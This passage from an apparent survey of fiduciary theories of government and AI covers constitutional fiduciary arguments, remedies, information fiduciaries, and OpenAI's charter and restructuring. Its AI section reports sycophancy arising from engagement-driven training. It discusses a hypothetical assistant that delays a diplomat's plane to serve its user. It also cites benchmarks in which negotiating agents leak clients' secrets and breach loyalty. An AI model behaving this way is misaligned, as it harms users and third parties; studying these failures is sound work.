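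Davis uses *Fiduciaries of Humanity* to illustrate the trouble with general ideas. In it, Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that the state's fiduciary position gives people a legal right to education. But influential courts in England and Australia have said that fiduciary duties only forbid conduct, and that any duty to act must come from another branch of law. They also argue that states owe duties to foreigners, including refugees. Davis points out that company directors generally owe fiduciary duties to the shareholders and not to everyone the company affects, so a government could be a loyal fiduciary for its citizens and still turn refugees away.

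A supporter of closed borders could use private law too, by comparing the state to a landowner. Owners may keep people off their land for reasons of their own, and some people think a self-governing country should have a similar right. Davis uses this argument, which he doesn't endorse, to show that private law offers analogies to both sides, so someone has to choose between the fiduciary and the owner before making the comparison. On his reading, Criddle and Fox-Decent make that choice with principles from Kant's moral philosophy.

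Criddle and Fox-Decent reject this description of their method, saying that they start from existing law and infer the moral principles that best explain it. That is a respectable way to argue, but Davis's examples show that fiduciary law is divided on the points where they need it to be clear. The examples do not show that their conclusions about refugees or education are wrong. Still, a reader who rejects their moral principles has little reason to accept those conclusions just because trustees and directors also owe duties of loyalty.

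Davis still sees some value in private-law thinking because it gives lawyers a way to answer people who treat the state as above the law. But he warns that it is a lawyer's way of thinking about politics and tends to give more power to courts and lawyers, even though Criddle and Fox-Decent describe their theory as neutral between political institutions.

Davis's work on pluralism, including a 2018 chapter in the *Fiduciary Government* collection, is about people who reject the state's claim to act for them. Colonial powers called themselves trustees for Indigenous peoples and used the idea to deny them property rights and self-government. As Davis summarizes his argument in *The Private Law State*, a fiduciary theory has difficulty accommodating anyone who claims a power to make law that does not come from the state, as many Indigenous peoples do. Criddle and Fox-Decent can offer them a government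 that acts in their name and treats them as joint authors of its projects, but these peoples want to make their own laws.

Later uses of the fiduciary idea have sometimes helped Indigenous peoples, as when the Supreme Court of Canada ordered a reassessment of the compensation for a flooded reserve. Davis objects that such gains come slowly and leave the state's claim to rule intact. This objection differs from Endicott's, and the purposes reply does not answer it, because a government could serve a good purpose with care and no self-interest and still be exercising authority that belongs to someone else.

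Defenders could answer that a fiduciary sometimes has a duty to give up power. A guardian's authority ends when the child grows up, and a state might similarly have to hand lawmaking over to an Indigenous nation. This would be an improvement on colonial trusteeship. But the analogy compares the nation to a child who has come of age, and it assumes that the state rightly held the authority until giving it back.

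## 2019 to 2021: The objections from legal history and from the lack of a remedy

Davis had argued in 2014 that nobody with the authority to impose fiduciary duties on American officials had ever done so. Several legal scholars thought the framers had done so in the US Constitution. Their view, called fiduciary constitutionalism, is that the Constitution is a fiduciary instrument, or at least that it imposes fiduciary duties on people who hold office under it.

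In 2004 Robert Natelson argued that the text of the Constitution contains five fiduciary duties. He derived a duty of care, for instance, partly from the minimum ages for presidents and members of Congress, and a duty to account from elections and impeachment. In 2017 Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman compared the Constitution to a power of attorney, a document that authorizes one person to act for another. In *The Fiduciary Social Contract* (2021), Lawson calls the Constitution "in form and fact, a kind of fiduciary instrument", but admits in a note that it is only partly or analogically one, because it binds people who never signed it.

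Andrew Kent, Ethan Leib and Jed Shugerman made a narrower claim in 2019. The president swears to "faithfully execute" his office and must take care that the laws are "faithfully executed". After studying centuries of English and American oaths with similar wording, they concluded that the two clauses forbid self-dealing, keep the president within the law and require diligence and good faith. This conclusion may not help much with hard cases. Law & Liberty's *Our Fiduciary President* discusses whether a president breaks his oath by vetoing a cut in farm subsidies to help his party in Iowa. He gains from the veto, but politicians gain from most popular decisions.

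Samuel Bray and Paul Miller, law professors at Notre Dame, criticized the whole school in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*. Miller was an unlikely opponent, since he and Gold had argued that public offices resemble those of private fiduciaries who serve a purpose.

### Plato's guardians

Natelson traced the fiduciary idea back to Plato. English translators of the *Republic* call the rulers of Plato's ideal state "guardians", and Natelson wrote that the word had the same fiduciary implications for eighteenth-century readers as it does today. He found duties of loyalty, impartiality and care in Plato's description of the rulers.

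Bray and Miller point out that Plato's Greek word, *phylax*, means someone who keeps watch, and that Homer uses it for sentries. Athenians had other words for people with duties more like a trustee's. A *synepitropos* was a joint guardian or co-trustee, and a *kyrios* was the head of a household, who controlled its property and acted as guardian for its women and children. Plato used neither word for his rulers. Several later scholars nevertheless cited Natelson for the claim that fiduciary government began with Plato. One article cited a chapter that relied on Natelson. Lawson and Seidman noticed the problem and said they did not rely on the word.

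The Greek text shows what Plato meant, but Natelson's claim was partly about eighteenth-century readers, and a misleading translation could still have influenced them. The more damaging criticism is that he also offered no evidence of whether those readers understood "guardian" in its legal or its everyday sense.

Cicero and Locke offer the theory more support. Cicero had a legal office in mind, the guardianship of a child, but he wrote only that government is like it. Locke wrote that the people should judge whether legislators had betrayed their "fiduciary power", which Bray and Miller take to mean judgment through elections or, as a last resort, rebellion.

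In *Fiduciary Law and the Law of Public Office* (2021), Leib and Kent reply that Locke's trust is more than a figure of speech. Definite rules follow from it, such as government by standing laws and impartial judges, and courts often enforce such rules. But Locke could have defended the same rules from consent and natural rights without mentioning a trust. Leib and Kent quote the political theorist John Dunn, who thinks that the idea of trust summarizes Locke's views and did not generate them.

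### Was there any fiduciary law in 1789?

People expect good faith in many dealings that have nothing to do with trustees. Some legal systems require it of both parties to a contract, and it is relevant to certain defences in libel law. So the word "faithfully" in the Constitution does not show that its drafters were thinking of fiduciaries.

The historical evidence about oaths illustrates the difficulty. Medieval coroners swore to execute their offices faithfully, and so did surveyors, curates and the men who inspected fences in colonial Connecticut. Bray and Miller add an example from 1761, when, before the coronation of George III, London's hackney coachmen and sedan-chair carriers had apparently agreed to raise their fares. The Privy Council ordered them to be out by four in the morning and to perform their duty "faithfully" without charging more. This did not make them fiduciaries, since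 a coachman could still pass over a stranger to pick up his cousin.

The example of the coachmen shows that a command to be faithful is not enough to create a fiduciary. It is less useful against the rest of the evidence, because coroners and surveyors did hold public offices, and English law restricted how officials could use their offices. It is still unclear whether that law had anything to do with private fiduciaries.

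In 1789, no lawyer would have spoken of "fiduciary law" as a single subject. Courts of equity administered trusts without a jury. Agency law developed mostly in the common-law courts, where juries could award punitive damages. Bailment, which covers people who hold someone else's goods, such as warehousemen, had its own rules. Lawyers have treated these as branches of one field only in the last fifty years or so.

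Anyone who says that the Constitution imposed enforceable fiduciary duties in 1789 therefore has to say which kind. Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution resembles a power of attorney, a trust or a fiduciary instrument of no particular type. The founders were also inconsistent. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 called officials the people's "trustees and servants", and the Massachusetts constitution of 1780 called them "substitutes and agents". Trustees and servants had quite different legal duties, so a drafter who called officials both was probably not importing either set.

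Lawson answers that ordinary people knew the basic idea of fiduciary duty well. Sudden deaths were common and lawyers were scarce, so most people would at some point deal with an executor, a guardian or an agent, or become one. This is plausible, and it would explain why the founders used these comparisons so freely. But a farmer who had been his brother's executor could agree that a president should serve others faithfully without expecting a court to supervise the president's accounts.

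Modern fiduciary law is poor evidence of what the people who ratified the Constitution understood, because they had never seen it. Yet Leib and Shugerman wrote in a separate article that Article II, which deals with the presidency, points to the obligations that corporate officers, trustees and lawyers have today. Bray and Miller accept that theories of interpretation that don't depend on the ratifiers' understanding would avoid this problem. Someone who thinks judges may develop the Constitution, as they develop the common law, could propose making it fiduciary now. The objection also does not apply to Criddle and Fox-Decent's general theory, which starts from the nature of public authority rather than from what Americans believed in 1789.

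### What the founders did not say

Richard Primus reviewed Lawson and Seidman's book in *The Elephant Problem* (2019). Bray and Miller report that he found the fiduciary Constitution missing from the ratification debates and from all the major constitutional disputes of the 1790s. Suzanna Sherry, in *The Imaginary Constitution* (2019), complained that the book leaves out what the founding generation did after the federal government began operating.

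Justice Story wrote the leading American treatises of the nineteenth century on constitutional law, equity, agency and bailments, so he was better placed than almost anyone to notice if the Constitution was a trust or an agency. Yet he used such language only figuratively, as when he called the Senate's power to try impeachments an "exalted trust".

Although silence is often weak evidence, the founders' silence about equity courts is stronger evidence because those courts supervised trustees closely, and supporters of a strong national government would surely have protested if they had thought the courts could supervise a president in the same way. But this silence is evidence only against duties that courts enforce. If the founders expected Congress and the voters to deal with disloyal officials, they had no reason to argue about equity courts.

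Primus and Sherry also objected that Lawson and Seidman present their conclusions as hypothetical, true only to the extent that the Constitution resembles a fiduciary instrument, but later rely on them to say what the Constitution means. Primus added that even if a power of attorney is the closest match, judges shouldn't necessarily read the Constitution like one, because it may need its own rules. Bray and Miller make the same point with poetry. A reader can expect a turn in the ninth line of a poem she knows is a sonnet, but has no such guide to a poem in no established form.

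In practice, Lawson uses the comparison mainly to argue for limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can give to agencies. An eighteenth-century agent could delegate when the job required it, or when custom or his appointment allowed it. *The Fiduciary Social Contract* considers when Congress's lack of expertise would make delegation necessary, and Lawson doubts that the usual appeals to expert agencies are enough to show that it is. The US Supreme Court has not adopted his approach, and in *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025) it kept its looser "intelligible principle" test.

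### Why fiduciary arguments spread

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, asked on the law blog Balkinization why so many scholars had taken up fiduciary arguments at about the same time, a trend he called "fiduciary creep". (He and Lina Khan had also criticized proposals to make technology companies fiduciaries, which the next section covers.) He speculated that academic fashion played a part, since older theories had become stale or too closely tied to one political side. He also suggested that scholars who had watched officials ignore unwritten rules of restraint wanted a respectable legal idea with which to resist those officials, and that in a bitterly divided country it is attractive to describe a struggle for power as a lapse in professional ethics.

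He also guesses that scholars introduce an abstract theory to take the politics out of a dispute, and that other scholars then adapt it until it reproduces the dispute. That would explain why these arguments changed political sides. Some used the fiduciary Constitution to attack the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, while he was president, and others used it to attack presidential self-dealing under Donald Trump. This history is a good reason to ask whether the person making a fiduciary argument would still accept it if the other party were in office, though it does not show that either argument was wrong.

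### A shared history of public and private office

Leib and Kent answer the charge of anachronism by suggesting that public and private fiduciary duties developed together in England, mainly in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They do not claim that the founders copied private fiduciary law into the Constitution.

Medieval officials often treated an office as property. They bought it from the Crown, left the work to deputies and kept most of the fees. Parliament banned the sale of many offices in 1551. Officials gradually came to owe duties to act honestly, stay within the law and account for public money. The Crown could take an official to court if he failed in these duties, and sometimes a private person could too.

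Public and private law were most closely connected in 1725 and 1726. Lord Macclesfield, the Lord Chancellor, had held in 1718 that trustees could keep the profits they made with trust money. Some of the money that litigants had deposited in his court then disappeared in the South Sea Bubble, the stock market crash of 1720, and Parliament impeached and convicted him in the resulting scandal. Peter King, who presided over the trial, succeeded him as Lord Chancellor and the next year decided *Keech v Sandford*, the case about the child's lease. The legal historian Joshua Getzler thinks that ideas about public office at the trial influenced King's ruling. If so, private law's strict rule against profits came partly from public law.

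In *Charitable Corporation v Sutton* (1742), Lord Hardwicke said that company directors held something like a public office, and that equity could deal with any breach of trust, whether in a "private, or public capacity". Leib and Kent also rely on *Lane v Cotton* (1701), a claim against the heads of the Post Office. Chief Justice Holt said in that case that anyone who takes on "a public trust" must serve his fellow subjects or face a lawsuit. But he was in the minority, and the other three judges held that the postmasters were not liable. The case shows that a leading judge thought of public office as a trust, but not that the courts held officials liable for breaching it.

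The rest of the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Courts applied *Keech* only irregularly until the House of Lords adopted its principle in 1795, and King himself later took bribes. Leib and Kent say that the similarities may be coincidences, and they concede that enforcement developed separately in public and private law. Their history weakens the complaint that fiduciary theorists bring something foreign into public law, but it gives much less support to the claim that the US Constitution created duties like those courts enforce against trustees.

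Getzler has also suggested that English judges took the modern rules of judicial review from Chancery's rules on how trustees may use their powers. This would explain why a fiduciary duty added so little to judicial review in the choice between lower fares and lower taxes, since judges would already have borrowed the useful part of trust law. Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, accepts the shared history and the rules against self-dealing, but calls it "risky business" to apply fiduciary doctrine straightforwardly to political office.

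### Who can sue, and for what

Bray and Miller think fiduciary constitutionalists avoid the question of remedies. Lawson and Seidman left the question "to another day". Leib and Shugerman listed constructive trusts, accounts of profits, injunctions and damages, but declined to work out the details.

Private fiduciaries do not all face the same remedies. A jury can award a principal punitive damages against her agent, while the beneficiary of a trust traditionally gets none but can claim the trustee's profits. A citizen who calls the president her fiduciary has to say which set of remedies she means. Bray and Miller go further and argue that if nobody can identify the remedy, there is reason to doubt that the relationship is fiduciary at all. That would be too strict as a general rule, since courts sometimes recognize a right before working out how to enforce it, but it is a fair challenge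 to anyone who says that public duties work like private ones.

The problem is more serious for some wrongs than for others. The table compares the trustee who bought Ana and Ben's field with an official who takes a bribe and an agency that adopts a bad policy. The last two columns describe mainly American federal law.

| | Trustee buys trust land | Official takes a bribe | Agency adopts a bad policy |
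|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Any beneficiary | The government | A person with a concrete injury from the policy |
| What they must prove | An unauthorized purchase | A bribe or secret profit | An unlawful or arbitrary decision |
| Remedy | Return of the land, the profit or compensation; removal | Recovery of the bribe; prosecutors can also seek a fine or prison | An order that sets the policy aside or stops it |
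| Immunity | None, though the deed may excuse honest mistakes | Little for bribery, but some for presidents' and legislators' official acts | Usually full immunity from damages for policy choices |

Bribery is the case closest to private law. Charles Reid, a senior prosecutor in Hong Kong, took bribes to obstruct prosecutions and put some of the money into houses in New Zealand. In *Attorney General for Hong Kong v Reid* (1993), the Privy Council decided that Reid held the houses on constructive trust for the Crown, so the Crown could also take any increase in their value. Similar reasoning would apply to the minister's 30,000 profit on the public field.

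The claimant in Reid's case was the government he worked for, not the people of Hong Kong. This fits Endicott's view that officials owe their fiduciary duties to the government. Leaving the claim to the government works well enough against a prosecutor, but badly when the official who made the money controls the government's lawyers.

The lawsuits over Donald Trump's hotels are an example of the lack of a remedy. The Constitution forbids federal officers to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. During his first term, hotel and restaurant competitors, members of Congress, and the governments of Maryland and the District of Columbia sued him over foreign governments' spending at his businesses. An appeals court held that the members of Congress lacked standing. The other suits were unfinished when he left office in 2021, and the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts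 to dismiss them as moot because there was no longer a live dispute.

Those plaintiffs mainly wanted the courts to stop the payments. Private law is useful here, since a claim for an account of profits would not have become moot in the same way: a trustee who resigns still owes the profits he made. But none of the plaintiffs had an obvious right to the money, and a private citizen generally can't claim it for the government unless a statute allows her to. A president is also immune from damages claims over his official acts under *Nixon v Fitzgerald* (1982), although it is hard to call running a hotel an official act.

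An agency that adopts a bad policy has usually taken nothing for itself, so there is no profit to recover. To challenge the policy in federal court, a person must show that it causes her a concrete injury, and a general interest in good government is not enough. The Administrative Procedure Act waives the government's immunity if she wants the court to set the policy aside, but not if she wants damages. Another statute allows some damages claims for officials' negligence but excludes claims based on policy choices.

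Defenders of the theory can reply that setting a decision aside is itself a remedy. Rescission is an ordinary response to a disloyal transaction, and a court does something similar when it strikes down a regulation. If an agency decided to close a hospital without answering the town's objections, a court could stop the closure. The order would be less useful if the hospital had already shut, because it would not compensate patients who had gone without treatment. The agency could often also make the same decision again with better reasons.

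In 2025, *Trump v CASA* widened the gap between public and private remedies. The US Supreme Court held that federal courts probably have no power to block a government policy for everyone, and should give full relief only to the people who sued. It reasoned that equity courts had no such remedy when Congress set up the federal courts in 1789, and it relied partly on Bray's research into the history of injunctions. People can still bring class actions, and the Court did not decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge set aside a regulation for everyone. In a private trust, when one beneficiary sues the trustee, the money goes back into the trust and the others benefit as well. A judge who took the comparison with a trust seriously would therefore have had a reason to protect all the beneficiaries at once.

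A public officer could also sue disloyal officials, much as the Crown once did and as the Attorney General still does with the trustees of charities. This works better against junior officials than against top officials. The US attorney general answers to the president, and his department defends federal agencies in court, so he is unlikely to sue the president or the agencies. State attorneys general are more independent and often sue federal agencies, but they too must show a concrete injury, usually to their own state.

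### Duties that bind without courts

Some defenders deny that a fiduciary duty must be enforceable in court. Leib and Galoob (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles and Public Offices*, argue that public institutions can follow fiduciary norms even though private law's remedies are unavailable. Leib and Kent point to oaths, accounts, fines, loss of office and impeachment, and argue that these are law, not just moral advice.

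Macclesfield's case supports them, since the House of Lords fined him £30,000. Impeachment in the United States is a weaker remedy because the Constitution limits the penalty to removal and disqualification from future office. Congress can remove a president who has enriched himself, but it cannot use impeachment to make him hand over the money.

Finn was also wary of involving judges. By 2010 he thought that existing judicial review left little need for trust law, and that calling the state a trustee was unlikely to give judges workable criteria. He described the attempt to turn the ideal into law as "an unnecessary distraction". Bray and Miller conclude that his theory was one of political morality, but that goes a little too far, because he did want the law to hold individual officials to standards of conduct.

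In *Political (Dis)Trust and Fiduciary Government*, Miller (2020) separates thick versions of the theory from thin ones. In a thick version, the fiduciary idea might explain why the state has authority, or give people particular legal rights. Fox-Decent's account of power without consent is thick, as is the argument he and Criddle make for a legal right to education. Miller prefers a thin version, which describes only the conditions under which a government truly represents its people.

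The lack of a remedy is a serious problem for a thick version under which people have legal rights, because a right is worth much less if nobody can enforce it. It hardly affects a thin version, which includes no such rights and therefore provides no way to recover the minister's 30,000.

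## 2016 to 2026: Fiduciary duties proposed for technology companies and AI systems

While some American scholars were looking for fiduciary duties in the Constitution, others wanted to impose them on technology companies, which also hold discretionary power over people who never negotiated its terms. The proposals differ over who owes the duty and to whom.

Three proposed duties would have different effects when a woman asks an AI assistant to find her a mortgage. If the company that built the assistant owes duties to its users, it may not steer her toward a lender that pays it a commission. If the assistant must be her loyal agent, it should bargain with lenders for her and not reveal the highest rate she would accept. If the company, or a very capable AI system, must serve humanity as a whole, the duty mainly concerns questions such as whether the system is safe enough to release, rather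 than her mortgage. Someone can accept one of these proposals and reject the others, and they can conflict, since an assistant that will do anything for her may harm everyone else.

### Information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, made the best-known proposal about companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He used "information fiduciary" for a company that, in his view, owes fiduciary duties to its users because it holds data about them. Balkin was partly trying to solve a problem in American free-speech law. In 2011 the US Supreme Court had struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing what doctors prescribed, and companies could argue that other privacy laws also violated their freedom of speech. Balkin answered that nobody thinks a lawyer has a free-speech right to sell her client's secrets. The client has to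 reveal them to get help and cannot easily check what the lawyer does with them. Balkin thought users of search engines and social networks are in a similar position.

The companies' duties would be narrower than a doctor's, because people don't expect a search engine to look after their health. A company's main duty would be not to gain people's trust to get their data and then use that data against them. One of Balkin's examples is a social network that sends voting reminders only to people it expects to vote for its preferred candidate. In 2018 fifteen Democratic senators proposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality for online companies in the Data Care Act, which Congress did not pass.

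Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen argued against treating technology companies as fiduciaries for their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main legal objection was that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, so its shareholders gained when users spent more time on the site and revealed more about themselves. If that was bad for users, the directors could not be loyal to both groups. Khan and Pozen also thought the comparison with doctors was too favorable to the companies, because doctors do not earn their living by selling their patients' attention to advertisers.

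Khan and Pozen suspected that calling technology companies fiduciaries might protect the companies' business model. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had suggested shielding companies that accepted fiduciary duties from many state and local privacy laws. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had spoken favorably of the idea. Khan and Pozen worried that it would draw attention away from breaking up the largest companies or restricting targeted advertising.

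Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders have never allowed a company to break the law. A company has to obey pollution rules even when breaking them would be profitable, and if the law made it a fiduciary for its users, its directors would have to respect that too. A 2019 New York bill would have explicitly put the duty to consumers ahead of any duty to shareholders, but it did not pass. Balkin also saw no reason to choose between fiduciary duties and antitrust law.

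Balkin has the stronger legal argument, because many investment advisers are companies with shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to their clients. Khan and Pozen's point about how the companies make money is harder to answer. An adviser who charges clients a fee can make money by serving them well, whereas a company that sells its users' attention has a constant incentive to test the limits of its duty. A fiduciary duty would probably help users little unless it also restricted how the company earned its money.

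### Duties to the users of AI assistants

Balkin was mostly concerned with data. The developer of an AI assistant also decides how the assistant talks, what it remembers and when it changes. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers therefore owe their regular users duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor.

Lange's argument starts from three features of the relationship between developer and user. The developer has discretion over important interests, such as the user's mental health and attention. The user cannot see how the developer trains or tests the system, so she cannot protect herself. She also comes to rely on the system as she tells it more about her life. Lange concedes that discretionary power over someone's welfare is not enough, since an employer has it over an employee without being his fiduciary. The developer becomes a fiduciary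 by undertaking to act in the user's interest, and Lange thinks it does this through the product's design. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses concern for the user and invites her to depend on it. Terms of service that deny any such duty would not cancel the undertaking.

This is the weakest step in the argument. A good salesman also seems attentive, and the law does not usually treat his manner as a promise to put the customer's interests ahead of the shop's. Lange's claim is more plausible for an app sold as a companion than for a general-purpose assistant, though he thinks it also applies to a general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months and entrusts with personal information.

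If he is right, a developer could breach its duty without harming anyone, like the trustee who paid a fair price for Ana and Ben's field. Developers train commercial assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This can make an assistant sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Lange thinks that a developer who lets measures of engagement or customer retention shape this training can have a conflict of interest, and that it must eliminate the conflict, neutralize it or stop. He also wants developers to monitor harm across all their users and to disclose when they materially change the assistant. These duties would restrict how the company makes money, so they address Khan and Pozen's worry better than a duty about data alone would. Lange does not say what a developer should do when its users' interests conflict, which he leaves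 for later work.

According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), at least eight states had sued OpenAI over similar conduct. They claimed that its chatbots pretend to be compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

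### What a loyal AI agent would do

Other researchers want the AI system itself to behave as a fiduciary would, because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, illustrates this with an AI financial adviser whose client asks it to maximize her wealth at retirement. It picks an extremely risky strategy because that has the highest expected return. Its designers then tell it to maximize the probability that she will have a comfortable minimum. This time her investments are worth a lot on paper, but selling them would destroy most of their value. A more capable system might cause a plane crash after betting against shares that would fall as a result.

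More detailed rules may not help much. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce ordinary speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued. He proposes telling an AI system to act as a fiduciary, because courts have already applied that standard to many situations that no rule foresaw. Nay values fiduciary duty mainly for its open-endedness, which Davis had counted against it.

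Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) tried to define in *AI loyalty* what a loyal AI system should do, mainly with Siri and Alexa in mind. They argued that designers should remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommending products that earn the developer money, and prominently show users any that remain. Users or auditors should be able to see the system's goals, and users should preferably be able to adjust them. Disclosure alone would not be enough, since companies would bury it in terms of use that nobody reads. Private law lets a beneficiary consent to a conflict after full disclosure, so their doubt is whether clicking "agree" is real consent.

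Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But the company that builds it has its own interests, so most of their criteria are demands on the designer.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Benthall and Shekman, sets out an engineering procedure for building loyal AI systems. The designer first works out the best interests of the people the system serves and combines them into an objective for it to pursue. This objective may be only partially ordered, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of outcomes. The designer then adds specific rules for particular settings, because a system that pursues an approximate goal can go wrong in ways that are hard to fix with more training. This combination of a general objective and specific rules is much like the structure of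 private law.

Deciding how far loyalty should go is harder. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a man who accidentally books a twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife for the same evening as dinner with a visiting secretary-general. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would share the man's scruples, and he would never have wanted the plane delayed. They admit that this answer fails if the user has no scruples, so they would also require the assistant to give other people's interests some minimum weight and to obey a few hard ethical limits. These limits are sensible, but they would come from someone other than the user, so loyalty to the user cannot justify them.

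*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes a stricter view of loyalty. Developers commonly train their models to be harmless as well as helpful, but the paper argues that a developer's own idea of harmlessness can deprive the user of a benefit, which would be a breach of loyalty by a human agent. It recommends that an AI agent be loyal to its user except when the user wants something illegal. This rule would suit the woman looking for a mortgage, but it would not protect people whom the agent can lawfully hurt. It also gives an AI agent less freedom than a human agent, who can refuse a lawful but nasty job and resign.

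*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson 2026) combines the two kinds of proposal by proposing fiduciary duty as both a principle for designing conversational agents and a legal standard for holding someone accountable. The combination makes sense, because a well-designed agent is little help to users if its developer can later change it without breaking any rule.

### Are current AI agents loyal?

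In January 2023, Nay ran one of the first tests of whether language models could apply the fiduciary standard, using thousands of labeled examples he built from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at that point was right 78 per cent of the time and its previous release 73 per cent. A model from 2020 scored 27 per cent, which was worse than guessing. These models are long out of date, but the improvement supported Nay's prediction that models would understand legal standards better as their general ability grew. The test measured only whether a model could recognize a fiduciary's obligations, not whether it would meet them.

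In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how AI models behave when they negotiate for someone. The benchmark has 252 situations, including refunds, bills, deposits and private sales. The model faces each situation seven times, with the counterparty using a different tactic each time, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. A program then checks the record for breaches of five duties from agency law: loyalty, staying within the authority the client gave, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Only the first three count toward the main score.

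Checking only whether an AI agent closes a deal can miss harm to the person it represents. Suppose a man selling a sofa tells his agent that he hopes for 300 but would take 200. If the agent mentions the 200 to the buyer, the sale may still close, but the buyer has no reason to offer more. In Liu's benchmark, a single sentence of this kind cut the measured negotiating gain from 0.70 to zero.

The models breached at least one duty in 48 per cent of their agreements. The rate ranged from 18 per cent for the best model to 96 per cent for the worst. The tasks were feasible, since simple programs that followed fixed rules completed 92 per cent of them faithfully. Models that made more deals tended to do better on the main score. A company choosing between models could therefore learn something from their deal rates, but its customers could not assume that any particular deal was loyal.

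Liu's simulated counterparties use a fixed formula to set the price of a disclosure, so the fall to zero is partly built into the benchmark. A real buyer might miss the hint or feel sorry for the seller. The breach rate is better evidence because it measures the models' own behavior, although simulated sales can't prove how often the models would commit breaches in real ones.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) covers more kinds of disloyalty, in 10,298 examples across 42 types of scenario. Some concern information that an agent gives away, such as when it bargains or seeks redress for its client. Others concern outsiders who try to influence an agent giving financial or shopping advice. An agent could keep every secret it was given and still recommend a bad investment after reading a misleading advertisement. The harms include lost money, worse decisions and lost procedural rights.

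### OpenAI's duty to humanity

The most ambitious proposal was OpenAI's description of its own duty in its 2018 Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Criddle and Fox-Decent had called states fiduciaries of humanity two years earlier, but no private company had made such a claim about itself so prominently. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity".

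OpenAI did not explain who could enforce this duty. It expected to need a great deal of money and promised to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders, which is much weaker than the no-conflict rule. The Charter's most definite promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project that shared its values, and help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

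OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but by then its chief executive had published another statement of its aims. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission but does not mention a fiduciary duty. Instead of repeating the promise to stop and assist, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) also noticed a shift in emphasis toward giving everyone access to AI and having society adapt to each new level of capability. Altman promises to be open about when and why the principles change, but a trustee cannot rewrite the terms of a trust just by announcing the change.

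Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement after it restructured. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the new wording is nearly identical to the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which also lacked the word "safe". However, the Charter also promised to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

OpenAI's duty has a firmer legal basis than the Charter, because it began as a charity. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning against the restructuring, quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and not to advance anyone's private gain. A state attorney general can hold the directors to that purpose, just as they can hold the trustees of a fund for the poor to theirs.

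### The bargain with the attorneys general

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company so that it could raise more money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued to stop it, negotiated for more than a year and agreed in October 2025 not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) asks whether OpenAI can save both humanity and its shareholders.

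California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and make safety a priority. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the main Delaware terms are that only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and that the company must share the nonprofit's mission and put public safety and security before shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions in all and considered the most important to be the requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security.

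That concession removes much of the conflict Khan and Pozen described, but only for one kind of decision. The directors must still consider shareholders when they decide on prices, products and most investments. The agreement also leaves ordinary corporate law in place. Under the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), even OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to each board's fiduciary duties under Delaware law.

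Critics of the deal saw some value in it. In an earlier comparison with the previous plans, Not For Private Gain said the final terms preserved the Charter, including the promise to stop and assist, but not the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once someone had developed it.

The people who enforce these terms inside OpenAI are mostly the people the terms are supposed to restrain. A year later, the Foundation had 11 directors, and all but two also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site. OpenAI had promised to add one director who served only the nonprofit, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. Parent organizations and subsidiaries often share directors, and the attorneys general had accepted the arrangement here. But nine people have to judge, as guardians of a charity, their own performance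 as directors of a business. Their position is close to that of the railway chairman who was on both sides of the order for iron chairs.

### Musk's lawsuit

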